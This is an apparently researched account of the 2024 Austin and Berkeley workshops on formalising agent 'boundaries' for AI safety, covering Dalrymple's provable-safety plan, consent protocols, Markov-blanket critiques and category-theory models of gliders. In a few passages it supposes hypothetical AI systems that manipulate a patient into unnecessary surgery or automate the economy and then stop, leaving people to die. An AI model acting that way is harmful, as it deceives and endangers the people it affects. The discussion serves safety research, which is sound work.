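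The organisers continued to describe the grant in different ways. On 28 February, Miyazono (2024) told supporters in *Atlas Computing updates* that ACX Grants had contributed $40,000 to the Austin workshop "for regranting", meaning that the organisers would pass it on to other people's projects. In April, Lakin wrote that the money was for "boundaries projects and workshops". Most of the money eventually went to the second workshop.

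### Who attended

All eight people named in the revised call attended, as did Manuel Baltieri, Jeff Beck, Abram Demski, Adam Goldstein and Lisa Thiergart. Lakin's attendance list contains only names, so the table sorts participants by what is known of their other work.

| Background | Participants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Andrew Critch, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant | 3 |
| Active inference | Manuel Baltieri, Jeff Beck | 2 |
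| AI with mathematical safety guarantees | David "davidad" Dalrymple, Evan Miyazono | 2 |
| Foresight Institute | Allison Duettmann | 1 |
| Independent research on boundaries | Chris Lakin | 1 |
| Not established | Adam Goldstein, Tushant Jha, Lisa Thiergart, Alex Zhu | 4 |

The three agent foundations researchers were already connected through their writing. Demski and Garrabrant had co-written a widely read introduction to embedded agency. Critch had posted his definition of a boundary on 30 October 2022, and Garrabrant had responded the next day with *Boundaries vs Frames*, according to the dates on GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong.

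Jha is also difficult to place, in his case because neither Lakin nor Dalrymple was willing to summarise his ideas. In the dialogue that Lakin published just before the workshop, Dalrymple said that they were very nuanced and easy to get wrong. Still, the organisers seem to have valued them, since Jha was among the first six participants.

Only two of the thirteen participants, Baltieri and Beck, appear to have come from active inference. Baltieri's Oxford slides had shown that he knew the field's weak points well, and Beck is a computational neuroscientist. Even if all four people in the last row had also worked on active inference, which seems unlikely, the field would still have been in the minority, with six participants.

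Both researchers were also among the five later additions. The people who conceived the workshop, set its questions and decided what it should produce came from AI safety or the organisations that supported it. Austin was therefore an AI safety meeting with two participants from active inference, rather than a meeting of two communities. The field's ideas were more prominent than its researchers, since Lakin proposed in the call to formalise boundaries with Markov blankets and put active inference first among the related work.

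Critch had found Friston's writings hard to follow, and two of the thirteen people in Austin worked with the same ideas, so he could have asked them for help. There is no record of whether he did. Baltieri helped to organise the Berkeley workshop two months later, so the Austin meeting created or strengthened at least one working relationship between the fields.

The call also named cell biology and computer security, but none of the nine participants with a known background was a cell biologist or primarily a computer security researcher. Duettmann had, however, chaired the San Francisco workshop on cryptography, security and AI.

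### The three days and what came of them

It is unclear who gave talks in Austin, how the participants divided their time, or whether they agreed on anything. Lakin had published questions in advance, including when to allow an exception to a boundary and how to define boundaries without a universal clock. In his newsletter two months after the workshop, he named the participants and funders and referred readers to a personal retrospective by Miyazono for the discussions. The Foresight Institute lists a recording of Lakin's talk *Conceptual Boundaries Workshop @ Vision Weekend US 2024*, without a date or summary.

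A few days before the workshop, Lakin suspected that Critch, Garrabrant and Dalrymple wanted different things from a theory of boundaries, but he had not yet spoken to Critch. In Austin he talked to Critch about boundary protocols, the rules for permitted crossings. Lakin realised during the workshop that he had been confusing violating a boundary, as a burglar does when he steals from a house but leaves it standing, with destroying it, as an arsonist does by burning the house down. He concluded that keeping agents safe depends more on preventing destruction than on preventing every violation.

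This is a useful correction to the idea in Lakin's call. A large leak isn't necessarily fatal, and Critch's infiltration formula gives no special weight to a leak that leaves the agent unable to maintain a boundary. Critch's property (d), which requires a living system to perpetuate itself through its own decisions, comes closer to capturing the difference. Lakin explained the distinction in a short post with everyday examples and no mathematics. Critch had not yet published anything on boundary protocols, so readers had to rely on Lakin's account of what Critch meant by them.

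Judged by the organisers' own aims, the workshop produced little that outsiders could use. No list of research directions and projects seems to have appeared, nor does the formal language for boundary-based ethics that Lakin had suggested. There is also no record of a cook using seed money to carry out a project that the chefs designed in Austin. The participants may have returned to their own research with better ideas. That would be a reasonable result for a planning meeting, but it would be almost impossible to trace.

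The Austin workshop did not cause the Berkeley workshop, the most visible event that followed it. Lakin was already planning the Berkeley workshop in January, at Dalrymple's request, with a venue, a month and a budget. The Austin discussions could have influenced its content.

Miyazono also had other ambitions for the network. In the February update, Miyazono grouped the boundaries meeting with small workshops on provable safety properties, which are mathematically checkable guarantees about an AI system. The organisers of these events had set up a mailing list, which Miyazono called "delightfully active", but it covered the connection between AI news and verifiable safety guarantees rather than boundaries. Atlas Computing's main goals for 2024 were similar: a conference for 200 people on AI designs with provable safety properties, more researchers trained in formal verification, and official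 support for the approach in the United States. None of these goals depended on a theory of boundaries, though one might eventually be used to define what a provably safe AI system should guarantee.

The workshop also produced few written results for a practical reason. After Austin, the organisers thought people needed a long block of time to write while they were still together, so they set aside most of a day for it in Berkeley.

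## What the Austin participants wanted a theory of boundaries to do

In their dialogue before the Austin meeting, Lakin asked Dalrymple whether his goal was "just to formalize a moral thing". Dalrymple said that ultimately it was, and roughly agreed that Critch and Garrabrant wanted something else. All three worked with Critch's definition of a boundary but wanted to use it for different things.

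| Researcher | What the theory should provide | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Prohibitions on harming people that a machine can check | A property strong enough for safety and simple enough for people to understand |
| Critch | Protocols that say when a crossing is permitted | A mathematical account of consent |
| Garrabrant | A definition that does not assume a clock | A substitute for time that still shows the direction of influence |

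### A safety requirement for the Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple's ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He borrowed this division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. Lakin could see how boundaries related to harm and autonomy, but not to cooperation. Dalrymple, who had not thought about this much, replied that an AI system could use boundaries to identify the humans in its model of the world, then treat them as players in a cooperative game. Otherwise, a system that could predict people very well might treat them like scripted characters in a video game.

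The injunctions were meant for Dalrymple's safety plan. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (Dalrymple, 2022) proposed to separate three jobs: learning a model of the world and what people want from it, planning with that model, and acting in real time. Before anyone deployed a plan, a program would try to prove that the plan was safe according to the model, so the program would also need a definition of "safe". The model would contain a range of probability distributions instead of a single best guess, and the proof would have to hold for all of them.

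Dalrymple's *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that a suitable definition exists. ("Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions.) A trajectory is the course of events in the model over a finite period. The hypothesis is that there are features of trajectories, f₁ to fₙ, that people can understand and that never rise above zero:

fᵢ(trajectory) ≤ 0 for every i

If all the features stay near zero, humanity is very likely to avoid an existential catastrophe. It must also be feasible, with technology that science can provide, to keep them at zero with high probability. This second condition excludes useless definitions, such as a feature that penalises every effect on the world, which would be safe but which a system could satisfy only by doing nothing.

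Dalrymple expected the right property, which he called Q, to lie between two extremes:

All principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The arrows mean "implies". Q is therefore much weaker than a complete account of human values, but strong enough to rule out extinction. *Safety First* (2024) includes Dalrymple's analogy that you can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. Dalrymple thought that Q could probably be built from boundaries, and he attributed much of his optimism to recent progress by Critch and Garrabrant.

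Dalrymple expected a requirement like this to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the person's Markov blanket. Curing cancer might even conflict with preserving the boundary.

Dalrymple argued that Q should be formal because informal judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and because written laws have helped to reduce bad behaviour. People are not good at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long, but he hoped that the best formal description of a boundary would be surprisingly short. As evidence that people can check long formal texts, he pointed to Google's code, where at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines.

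Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* (2023) collects Dalrymple's statements about what such a system might do, including the idea of a "night watchman", a single powerful AI system that would guarantee its citizens basic security and do nothing else. Each citizen would have a score of at most zero, lowered by violations of their boundaries and by any shortfall in basic resources, and the system's score would be the lowest of these.

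Using the minimum has odd effects. Suppose everyone has enough resources, and a serious assault counts as −5 and a trivial one as −1. If one citizen in a million suffers the serious assault, the score is −5. If all million suffer the trivial one, the score is −1, so the watchman would prefer the second outcome. And if the watchman cannot prevent one serious assault, preventing others that are equally bad does not improve the score.

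Lakin shared the hope for a minimal morality, but he disagreed with asking an AI system to minimise violations for its citizens. Such a system would have to police what people do to each other, while a system that only had to respect boundaries would not. Dalrymple's 2022 plan started with something closer to respecting boundaries. For an initial period after deployment, the features would count only the difference that the system's own actions made.

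Dalrymple accepted that boundaries alone would not be enough. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined an AI system that automates the entire economy, waits until humans can no longer run it, and then stops. Everyone dies, but nobody's boundary has been crossed. Lakin replied that if the system had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be theft. That reply requires an agreement and a theory of promises. Dalrymple's night watchman would address the problem more simply because it must also guarantee resources, but the protection would then come from that guarantee rather than from boundaries.

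The same commenter argued that it would have been ethical to kill Hitler in 1940. Lakin wondered whether the theory might need to minimise the net number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. He was not sure how else to deal with the case.

### Critch's boundary protocols and the surgeon

In the call for applications, Lakin treated boundary protocols as exceptions to a general ban on violations. Dalrymple's standard example was a patient who consents to a surgeon cutting out a tumour. Without a protocol, the patient could not stop an overzealous protector from blocking the operation.

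Critch's infiltration formula can't distinguish surgery from a stabbing, because in both cases a blade changes the inside of the body without going through the person's perceptions and decisions. Critch's test for the two paramecia was whether the organism's own decision rule opens the boundary, but a patient under general anaesthetic isn't deciding anything. The patient decided days earlier, so a protocol has to let that decision authorise the surgeon to cross the boundary later.

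In notation invented for this report, let Cₜ be 1 if the agent's earlier decisions permit a crossing at time t, and 0 otherwise. The safety requirement could then ignore infiltration whenever Cₜ is 1. This would let the surgeon operate, but also remove a healthy kidney during the same hour. Cₜ must therefore depend on what the crossing does, and not just on when it happens. Critch had discussed a similar limit using the example of an electrician with permission to repair a house, who may alter the wiring but may not hack the thermostat so that it sends emails from the owner's account.

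Lakin added that consent does not always excuse a violation. He suggested thinking of a promise as giving someone a piece of yourself, because they plan around it, so withdrawing it outside the terms of the original agreement takes something from them. This idea might help with contracts, but it fits surgery badly, since patients can normally change their minds up to the last moment and owe the surgeon nothing.

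Manipulation is harder to deal with. An AI system could talk a healthy person into an unnecessary operation. Its words would arrive through the ears, so infiltration would be zero, and the patient would sign the form, so C would be 1. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* argued that knowing an attacker can reach you only through the expected channels does not help much. The commenter added that people can even harm themselves by reasoning about a hostile environment, if their mental model of it becomes a harmful program running in their heads. Lakin agreed, and said that only the defender could reliably take responsibility for preventing this. The commenter replied that humans don't understand their own minds well enough, and that against a superintelligent environment the only responsible course might be to take in no information for a very long time.

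Dalrymple thought that Critch's full vision of protocols would be "strictly superior" to his own approach if it worked, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. He hoped that Critch, perhaps with help from others in Austin, could at least indicate how.

### Garrabrant and the problem of time

Lakin understood Garrabrant to be thinking about boundaries in general, not only those around agents, as a way to keep causes local and events predictable. Garrabrant wanted to define them without assuming time. One question in the call had been how to get from Critch's physical time to logical time, and Dalrymple was interested in an option between the two.

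Critch's definition uses discrete time, in which the whole world moves from t to t+1 together, so the length of a step affects what counts as a violation. Suppose light from a lamp affects the eye almost at once and the brain 50 milliseconds later. With steps of 10 milliseconds, the formula correctly treats the lamp as influencing the brain only through the eye. With steps of one second, the light passes through the eye and reaches the brain within a single step. The state of the eye at time t is not yet affected by that light, so the lamp gives extra information about the brain at t+1, and ordinary sight counts as infiltration under the formula.

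Very short steps have the opposite problem. If a poison works over a whole day, its effect in any millisecond is tiny, so even the largest leak at a single step may look harmless. A neuron and a nation would need different step lengths, but Critch's model uses the same one for everything. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch says a later version could add an adjustable time resolution, but doubts that this is crucial. Critch also leaves out relativity, in which time passes differently for different observers, and does not expect the omission to make the concept useless.

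Dalrymple preferred a partial causal order, in which one event comes before another only if it can influence it, and events that cannot influence each other have no order. The rule for a perfect boundary could then be that every causal path from an event outside to an event inside passes through an event at the passive boundary. The lamp and the brain satisfy this whether the signal takes a millisecond or an hour. Critch's aggregation function would have to change, because there would be no time steps to average over. One could add up the leaks at all the events inside the agent, but the total would depend on how finely one divided the world into events. Dalrymple thought a partial order might be adequate for his purposes.

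**Logical time** orders events by which conclusions and calculations rely on which others, even when that differs from the physical order. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, gives an example from chess. My guess about your next move influences my move, which influences your next move. I physically move first, but if my guess is good because I have worked through the position just as you will, then the result of your calculation has in a sense affected my move before you have done the calculation.

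This would change what the variables in the definition stand for. Imagine two identical programs in sealed rooms. No signal passes between them, so there is no infiltration in the physical sense. But anyone who learns what one program will output also learns what the other will. Ordinary conditional mutual information cannot capture this dependence, because the program's present state already determines its output, leaving no uncertainty. The definition would need probabilities for the results of calculations that nobody has finished. Logical induction, which Garrabrant helped develop in 2016, provides such probabilities.

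In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant (2022) explains why he thought the change was worthwhile. Sorting a world's objects into those inside and outside an agent works for a body made of atoms, but less well for a gene, a meme, an algorithm or an organism that its environment is predicting. For these, he would start from all possible states of the world and look for two sets of properties that are independent except where they overlap at the boundary. He expected "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones. Critch largely agreed and wanted the concept to cover social boundaries too. The two mostly discussed which words to use.

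However, Garrabrant's mathematics, finite factored sets, could not yet represent the direction in which information flows, the part of Critch's definition he most admired. Replacing clock time with his approach would therefore have meant losing that direction, at least for now. Garrabrant called his view of time a prediction about future theories, not practical advice. He added that interesting results about boundaries would be welcome even if they relied on a simple notion of time. This seems right for Dalrymple's purposes. Protecting people from violence probably doesn't require logical time, although protecting them from a system that can predict their every choice might.

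### Demski's grasshopper

Demski, who was also in Austin, had doubted that Markov blankets could represent an agent's boundary. Lakin's *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* presents the argument as a fictional conversation, which Demski had commented on. In the example, a model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times, and a grasshopper may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. A blanket around both possible paths also contains empty air, while one around only the regions the grasshopper is certain to occupy will no longer contain it once it jumps.

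Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat and explains why watching the grasshopper does not help. A Markov blanket is defined on the model before anyone learns a particular variable's value, so it has to cover both possible hops. One could give the model a variable that follows the grasshopper wherever it goes, but building that model requires having already found the agent. Labelling atoms instead of regions does not help either, because animals eat, breathe and shed cells, and which atoms they take in also depends on events.

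Wentworth replied that Demski was considering only "structural" blankets, which consist of fixed points in a causal diagram. A blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside independent of the outside. "The amount of light falling on the grasshopper's eye" is such a variable, even though the eye may be in different places. Demski accepted this and added a note that his argument made an unnecessary assumption. Lakin's post also mentions three other alignment researchers who disagreed with the criticism or did not understand it.

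The reply keeps Markov blankets usable but makes it harder to describe cause and effect across them. Critch wants to say that the environment acts on the passive boundary and the agent acts through the active one. In a causal diagram, stating this means asking what would happen if somebody changed a variable. It's clear what it means to change the light in a particular region, but less clear what it means to change the light at the grasshopper's eye, because the eye's position depends on how the grasshopper responds to light. Demski reported that Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied with Wentworth's answer but wanted to know how much of this causal structure one could recover. Another commenter suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, with rules that connect changes in one to changes in the other.

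Someone who knew the quantum version of the free energy principle answered Lakin differently. On this view, physics describes objects, and position is one of an object's properties, like its temperature or hunger. When the grasshopper hops, its properties change but its boundary stays the same. Lakin asked how an AI system would locate these properties, and this part of the objection still seems unanswered. A blanket can follow an agent once somebody has specified what to follow, but Dalrymple needs a system that can find people in its own model of the world.

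### Boundaries that people choose

Even a perfect method for finding boundaries would not settle which ones an AI system should respect. In a comment on the dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple, Miyazono noted that some boundaries have several possible locations, and somebody has to choose between them. Property rights and municipal borders depend on law and custom, and vary widely. Miyazono saw an advantage in allowing such choices, since a system could then enforce boundaries that the law already protects.

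Matters of life and death also involve choices. Miyazono asked when a foetus or baby gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia is always a violation if a body's boundary depends on its continued metabolism. Another question was how much of a toxin one person may expose another to, given that we all breathe out carbon dioxide. Miyazono guessed that boundaries found in nature might be enough for preserving life, and that the workshop might treat the rest as out of scope. This guess looks optimistic given the examples. Even if a formula could measure how separate a foetus is from its mother at each week of pregnancy, people would still have to decide how much separation gives the foetus its own boundary.

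Lakin raised a different difficulty in the dialogue. He suggested that other agents are sovereign, from your point of view, because you don't know what goes on inside them. If you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, the boundary would disappear for you. Critch's formula gives a similar result for an observer who knows the entire history of the world in advance. Such an observer has no uncertainty left to reduce, so every leak equals zero, whatever happens to the person. A requirement measured this way would weaken as the AI system became more knowledgeable, which is when people would need it most.

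One solution is to calculate the leak with probabilities that do not depend on what the AI system privately knows. The Open Agency Architecture could supply them, because its world-model is supposed to be understood and reviewed by humans. Dalrymple's idea of treating humans as players regardless of how predictable they are would also help. But both solutions protect the person because somebody has decided that the person counts, and no longer because of the boundary.

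Political philosophers have argued about similar questions for decades. One critic told Critch and Dalrymple that their approach shared a lot with the libertarian tradition, in which people have rights that others may not infringe even for a good cause. The critic advised enthusiasts to read that literature before reinventing it. Dalrymple acknowledged that his "night watchman" came from Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state in the 1970s.

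The critic also recommended the literature on non-domination, which argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. This is a serious problem for a theory based on infiltration, which measures influence over the histories that are likely to occur. A night watchman that could control everyone but almost certainly won't might have an infiltration score close to zero. To count its power as a threat, the theory would also have to consider what the watchman could do if it chose.

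### Where active inference could help

Active inference could contribute most to finding boundaries and describing how they change. Friston's equations usually treat time as continuous, which would remove the need to choose a step length. But they still use the same time everywhere, which would not satisfy Garrabrant. The theory applies to communities as well as single organisms, and some of its supporters accept that a creature has several blankets, which can shift. This suits Miyazono's harder cases better than a single fixed boundary does.

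Active inference would need more work to handle the grasshopper. Demski thought that it made the same mistake about blankets, and his later concession only partly answers this objection. Friston's partition depends on which variables directly influence which. If those variables are fixed regions of space, they will fail to track the grasshopper too. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) traces the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time. An animal's actions change what it senses next, so it is far from obvious that the intuition applies to animals.

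Finding a blanket also doesn't mean finding something worth protecting. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries too. Active inference might distinguish the grasshopper from the rock by which of them acts to keep itself within familiar limits. This would help Dalrymple, who has to identify living people before he can protect them.

Active inference offers much less help with consent, domination or the choice between possible boundaries, because these are questions about what people are allowed to do to each other. An active inference model might predict whether a patient will agree to an operation, but it would not show whether the agreement permits the surgeon to operate. A manipulative system could also use the same predictions to get the patient to agree.

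## The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop in Berkeley, April 2024

Participants in Austin had explored possible uses for a theory of boundaries. For Berkeley, the organisers wanted people to make mathematical design decisions and leave with a model specific enough to be useful. Miyazono remarked that this raised the question of what the model should be useful for. Dalrymple, Critch and Garrabrant each had a different answer, but Dalrymple could not come to Berkeley, and there is no sign that Critch or Garrabrant attended.

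### Plans, money and dates

Lakin had wanted to run larger workshops from the beginning. In the call for the Austin meeting, he expected to hold them in mid-2024, and he considered both a general meeting and meetings on single fields, such as boundaries in biology or in computer security. By December he was planning one in Berkeley for the spring. In January, at Dalrymple's request, he described a plan for five days in April at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. The subject was now mathematics, which suited Dalrymple, who needed a definition that a machine could check. The change also made the cell biologists and computer security researchers Lakin had hoped to see in Austin less likely to come to Berkeley.

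Lakin sought up to $93,392 for the workshop but thought it would probably cost about $75,000. Part of the money came from a $40,000 grant from Scott Alexander. Lakin later reported that the grant had paid for the workshop and that he had passed the leftover $10,100 to other projects. If the remaining $29,900 all went to the Berkeley workshop, it covered about two-fifths of the expected cost. Lakin offered the full accounts only on request, so the final cost and the other sources of money remain unclear.

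The dates are also uncertain. During the workshop, Lakin told newsletter readers that it was "running this week for 5 days" and invited a few guests for the Sunday morning. Miyazono counted four days, from Thursday to Sunday. Both would be right if people arrived on Wednesday, though neither says so. One participant published an account on 25 April, so the Thursday-to-Sunday sessions could have been on 4–7, 11–14 or 18–21 April. In any case, the organisers had only about two months after Austin to invite people and turn the earlier discussions into a programme.

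### Who came to Berkeley

Baltieri joined Lakin and Miyazono as an organiser. They deliberately invited more people with strong mathematical backgrounds, including some they knew tended to approach problems through formal definitions. They had also hoped more people from Austin would come, but many were unavailable, perhaps partly because of the short notice. Miyazono thought their absence had changed the workshop's approach.

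No full list of participants appears to be public. Besides Baltieri and Miyazono, Martin Biehl, Nathaniel Virgo, Sophie Libkind and Topos Institute co-founder Brendan Fong certainly attended. Lakin presumably did too, since he ran the event and invited the Sunday guests. Libkind, who had spoken at the 2021 summit on abstractions, wrote in Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* that "many fellow Topos researchers" were there. She also mentioned a Kevin and a David in one of the small groups.

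Kevin is probably Kevin Arlin. A month earlier, Arlin had attended a meeting between Topos and Oxford's computer science department, described in *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* on LocalCharts, a website where category theorists share notes. There he worked out a definition of a double operad, a structure for describing how systems fit together and how to compare them. Libkind's group in Berkeley used the same structure. David is harder to identify, but he may be David Spivak. David Jaz Myers is another candidate because he was developing the theory behind double operads, but Libkind calls him "David Jaz" and associates plain "David" with a different piece of mathematics.

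The Oxford meeting also helps to explain why so many category theorists were interested in boundaries. Atlas Computing, Miyazono's organisation, had supported the trip with a grant, so Miyazono already had a connection with Topos, which also has premises in Berkeley. One of the open questions on the Oxford agenda was close to Critch's. The category theorists wanted to measure how much detail about a system is lost when someone divides it into parts and makes assumptions about which parts influence which. Critch's infiltration and exfiltration measure this loss for one particular division.

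The agenda also included how to bring infra-Bayesian ideas into the study of changing systems. Infra-Bayesianism, which came out of alignment research, is a way of reasoning with sets of probability distributions instead of just one. So some of the category theorists were already using ideas from alignment before the workshop.

Miyazono estimated that about 40% of the Berkeley participants normally attended only applied category theory conferences, and another 40% only artificial life conferences. The remaining 20% preferred events like this one, which were interdisciplinary or on the edge of academia.

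| | Austin | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three days | Four or five days |
| Aim | Explore what a theory of boundaries could do | Choose a mathematical model |
| Participants | 13, all named | Number unknown, about nine identifiable |
| Largest known groups | Agent foundations | Applied category theory and artificial life |
| Dalrymple | Attended | Could not attend |
| At both | Baltieri, Lakin, Miyazono | Baltieri, Lakin, Miyazono |

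All three people known to have attended both workshops helped organise the Berkeley one. The other Berkeley participants therefore probably learned about the Austin workshop from them rather than from the researchers who had set out the competing aims. Critch could have explained which features of the definition mattered most, and Garrabrant could have questioned its use of time in front of people who had other ways to represent time.

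The Berkeley workshop barely brought alignment theorists together with active inference researchers. No known participant was an agent foundations theorist, though Lakin worked on boundaries independently and Miyazono ran a non-profit. Baltieri is the only one with a clear connection to active inference from the organisers' earlier events, and by October 2023 he was already recommending control theory as a simpler place to start. There might have been others who can't be identified from Miyazono's percentages, which are based on the conferences people attend. Someone who goes to artificial life conferences may also work on active inference, as Baltieri and Chris Buckley do.

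In September 2024, Topos held a workshop for experts in category theory and active inference. Topos Institute's *ACT2Infer* says the workshop was meant to begin clarifying the principles of active inference through category theory, which suggests that the Berkeley participants had made little progress on this in April. Adam Goldstein and Alex Zhu, whose backgrounds were unclear from the Austin list, both attended in September. If they already worked on active inference in February, Austin had more people from that field than its list suggests, and possibly more than Berkeley.

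The Berkeley workshop is better described as a meeting where category theorists and artificial life researchers discussed a question that alignment researchers had posed. Artificial life researchers study patterns that appear, move and fall apart, and a definition of a boundary has to cover such patterns. Category theorists can say precisely what it means for one system to be part of another. But neither group had a particular safety requirement to satisfy, and the person who did was absent.

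### Talks, small groups and a day for writing

The organisers planned a talk and a small-group session each morning, followed by another small-group session and a longer discussion in the afternoon. But on the first day, Thursday, the participants wanted to continue discussing Biehl's morning talk, so the small groups met only after lunch.

Category theorists often describe a whole by how its parts fit together. One of Thursday's groups looked for a way to do the reverse and specify a thing by the wholes it takes part in, much as one might identify a kidney by what it does for a body before describing its tissue. The other group tried to represent gliders, the moving patterns in cellular automata, as closed systems that can have several possible next states. Gliders interested Biehl because they share features with living things and machines, such as moving and maintaining themselves, but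 occur in worlds with exact rules. In *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, Biehl hoped that a formal account of gliders would support proofs about the safety of interactions between organisms and AI systems.

The participants found Virgo's talk on Friday morning so engaging that they agreed to redirect the rest of the workshop to developing related ideas. Miyazono described the talk's subject as control theory, and Libkind more specifically as the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, which Baltieri had also mentioned in Oxford.

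Control theory gave a mixed group a common subject. It was a slightly odd choice for a workshop on boundaries, since it normally takes the boundary between controller and environment as given. The participants would have needed to add something to the theory to say where an agent ends and its environment begins.

They split into two groups after the talk. The first wrote down the key words and mathematical symbols Virgo had used, then tried to separate the ideas he cared about from incidental choices of notation. This led to Libkind's post, which urged the organisers of any later workshop to settle the basic vocabulary in advance. The second group, whose work Biehl wrote up, tried to generalise the law of requisite variety, another result from cybernetics. Roughly, the law is that a controller facing many different disturbances needs enough different responses to counter them. A thermostat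 that can only turn the heating on or off, for example, cannot cool a room during a heatwave.

The organisers had decided after Austin to set aside most of Saturday for writing. The need for this had also been clear at the Oxford meeting in March, where Owen Lynch, one of its organisers, had left time for notes at the end of each day. According to LocalCharts, participants were by then tired from a day of mathematics, looking forward to dinner and tempted to carry on talking. Some wrote a lot and others wrote nothing. The Berkeley writing sessions led to at least four pieces, two by Biehl and one each by Libkind and Kevin. Kevin's came from a small group that also met on Saturday to discuss nondeterminism, where a system's present state allows more than one future.

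Several people left on Sunday morning, when the visitors arrived, and the remaining participants mostly chatted about a wide range of topics. The group therefore had about two days for mathematics, and the first had passed before they agreed on a subject. This left little time to choose a model, particularly for people who did not yet share a vocabulary.

### What Miyazono thought of the workshop

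The organisers had hoped that Dalrymple would help moderate, but he could not come. Much of the moderating fell to Miyazono, who had not expected to do so much of it and later described taking it on as an act of hubris. Miyazono knew too little of the mathematics to contribute to it, but had expected to make proposals that the group could improve. Other people turned out to be much better at finding a starting point that everyone accepted. Baltieri and Fong took over, and Miyazono thanked them for it.

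Miyazono also published links to the write-ups before reading them, and warned readers not to expect answers to questions about them. This was candid and got the work out quickly. But the workshop had no obvious replacement for Dalrymple, who understood the mathematics and knew what his safety plan required. Baltieri and Fong could judge whether a definition was mathematically sensible, but it is less clear who could have told the participants if an elegant definition was of no use for protecting people.

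After the workshop, Miyazono wanted separate names for the two kinds of boundary that Baltieri's slides had suggested. "Membranes" would be the edges of agents' bodies, even when they are not made of matter, and "margins" or "viability regimes" would be the limits of the conditions in which agents do well. A castaway who runs out of food has crossed a margin, but their membrane is intact. A rule that protected both might forbid an AI system from automating the economy and then stopping, a case a commenter had raised with Lakin.

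Miyazono wanted the work to continue but hoped somebody else would lead it, and admitted to having said the same before both workshops. One option was to hold the next meeting alongside a conference that most participants would attend anyway. This was difficult because the two main groups came from different fields, and no single conference would attract both.

### A problem that might lead away from Critch

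After the workshop, Baltieri, Fong and Miyazono discussed organising something on a new theme, how to recognise the same boundary violation in different scientific models. Miyazono related this to Dalrymple's programme, which seemed to aim for many separate but compatible collections of scientific theories instead of one enormous model. If a safety rule forbids a violation in one collection, a machine needs to recognise the same violation in another.

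A simple version of the requirement can be written with a function f that translates each history h in a detailed model into a history in a coarser one:

h contains a violation ⇔ f(h) contains a violation

The double arrow means "exactly when". As an invented example, suppose the detailed model records a patient's earlier decisions, while the coarse model records only whether somebody has cut the patient's skin. A stabbing and an operation with consent are different histories in the detailed model, but f translates both into "cut". Any rule in the coarse model must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. The coarse model needs at least enough detail to separate permitted crossings from violations.

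This is a concrete problem, and a solution would be useful to anyone building a world-model from theories in several sciences. But Miyazono acknowledged that pursuing it could lead far from Critch's formulation. Critch divides one world into four parts and measures the leaks between them in bits. In the new problem, each model already has its own definition of a violation, possibly quite different from the others, and the task is to determine whether the definitions agree. Critch's formula would not automatically pass this test, because the number of bits can change when a model leaves out detail. The same event might then exceed a fixed tolerance in one model and fall below it in another.

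## The mathematical problems written up in Berkeley

Nobody can check whether something has violated an agent's boundary without first identifying the agent. In his first write-up from Berkeley, Biehl explains why mathematicians can't yet do this properly even for a glider, a small pattern in a world with very simple rules.

### The glider

That world is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970. It is a grid of cells that all change together, one step at a time. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. The rules involve no randomness, so the present grid determines every later grid.

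A glider has five live cells. It cycles through four shapes, and after four steps the first shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. The cells stay where they are and only switch on and off. After eight steps the glider shares no live cells with its starting position, yet anyone watching would say the same glider had moved across the grid.

According to Biehl, gliders have an unusual boundary that moves, that the glider itself maintains, and that can form or break over time. Biehl says that categorical systems theory, and mathematics in general, can't yet describe systems that move through another system, grow inside it, appear and disappear, or copy themselves. Patterns similar to gliders also occur in neural cellular automata, whose rules come from a neural network, and in chemicals that react as they spread.

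### Splitting the grid into two machines

The obvious approach is to treat the glider as one machine and the rest of the grid as another. Biehl uses Moore machines, which *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) also uses to represent agents. A Moore machine has a set of states and two rules. The readout rule determines the machine's output from its present state. The update rule determines its next state from its present state and input. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. Its output is a red light when locked and a green light when unlocked. A coin unlocks it, a person walking through locks it again, and pushing it while it is locked changes nothing.

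In Biehl's attempt, the glider has states V and output A, and its surroundings have states E and output P. Each machine's output is the other's input:

A = α(V), next V = ν(P, V)

P = β(E), next E = η(E, A)

Here α and β are the readout rules, and ν and η are the update rules. The letters match Critch's viscera, active boundary, passive boundary and environment. The attempt is close to Critch's definition with perfect boundaries and no randomness, except that A and P are signals between the machines instead of separate parts of the world. It would succeed if the two connected machines behaved exactly like the Game of Life.

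It fails for two reasons. One is that the division into glider and surroundings should last only from when a glider forms until something destroys it, but the two machines are permanent. Even a grid with no live cells would have to contain a glider machine in some state.

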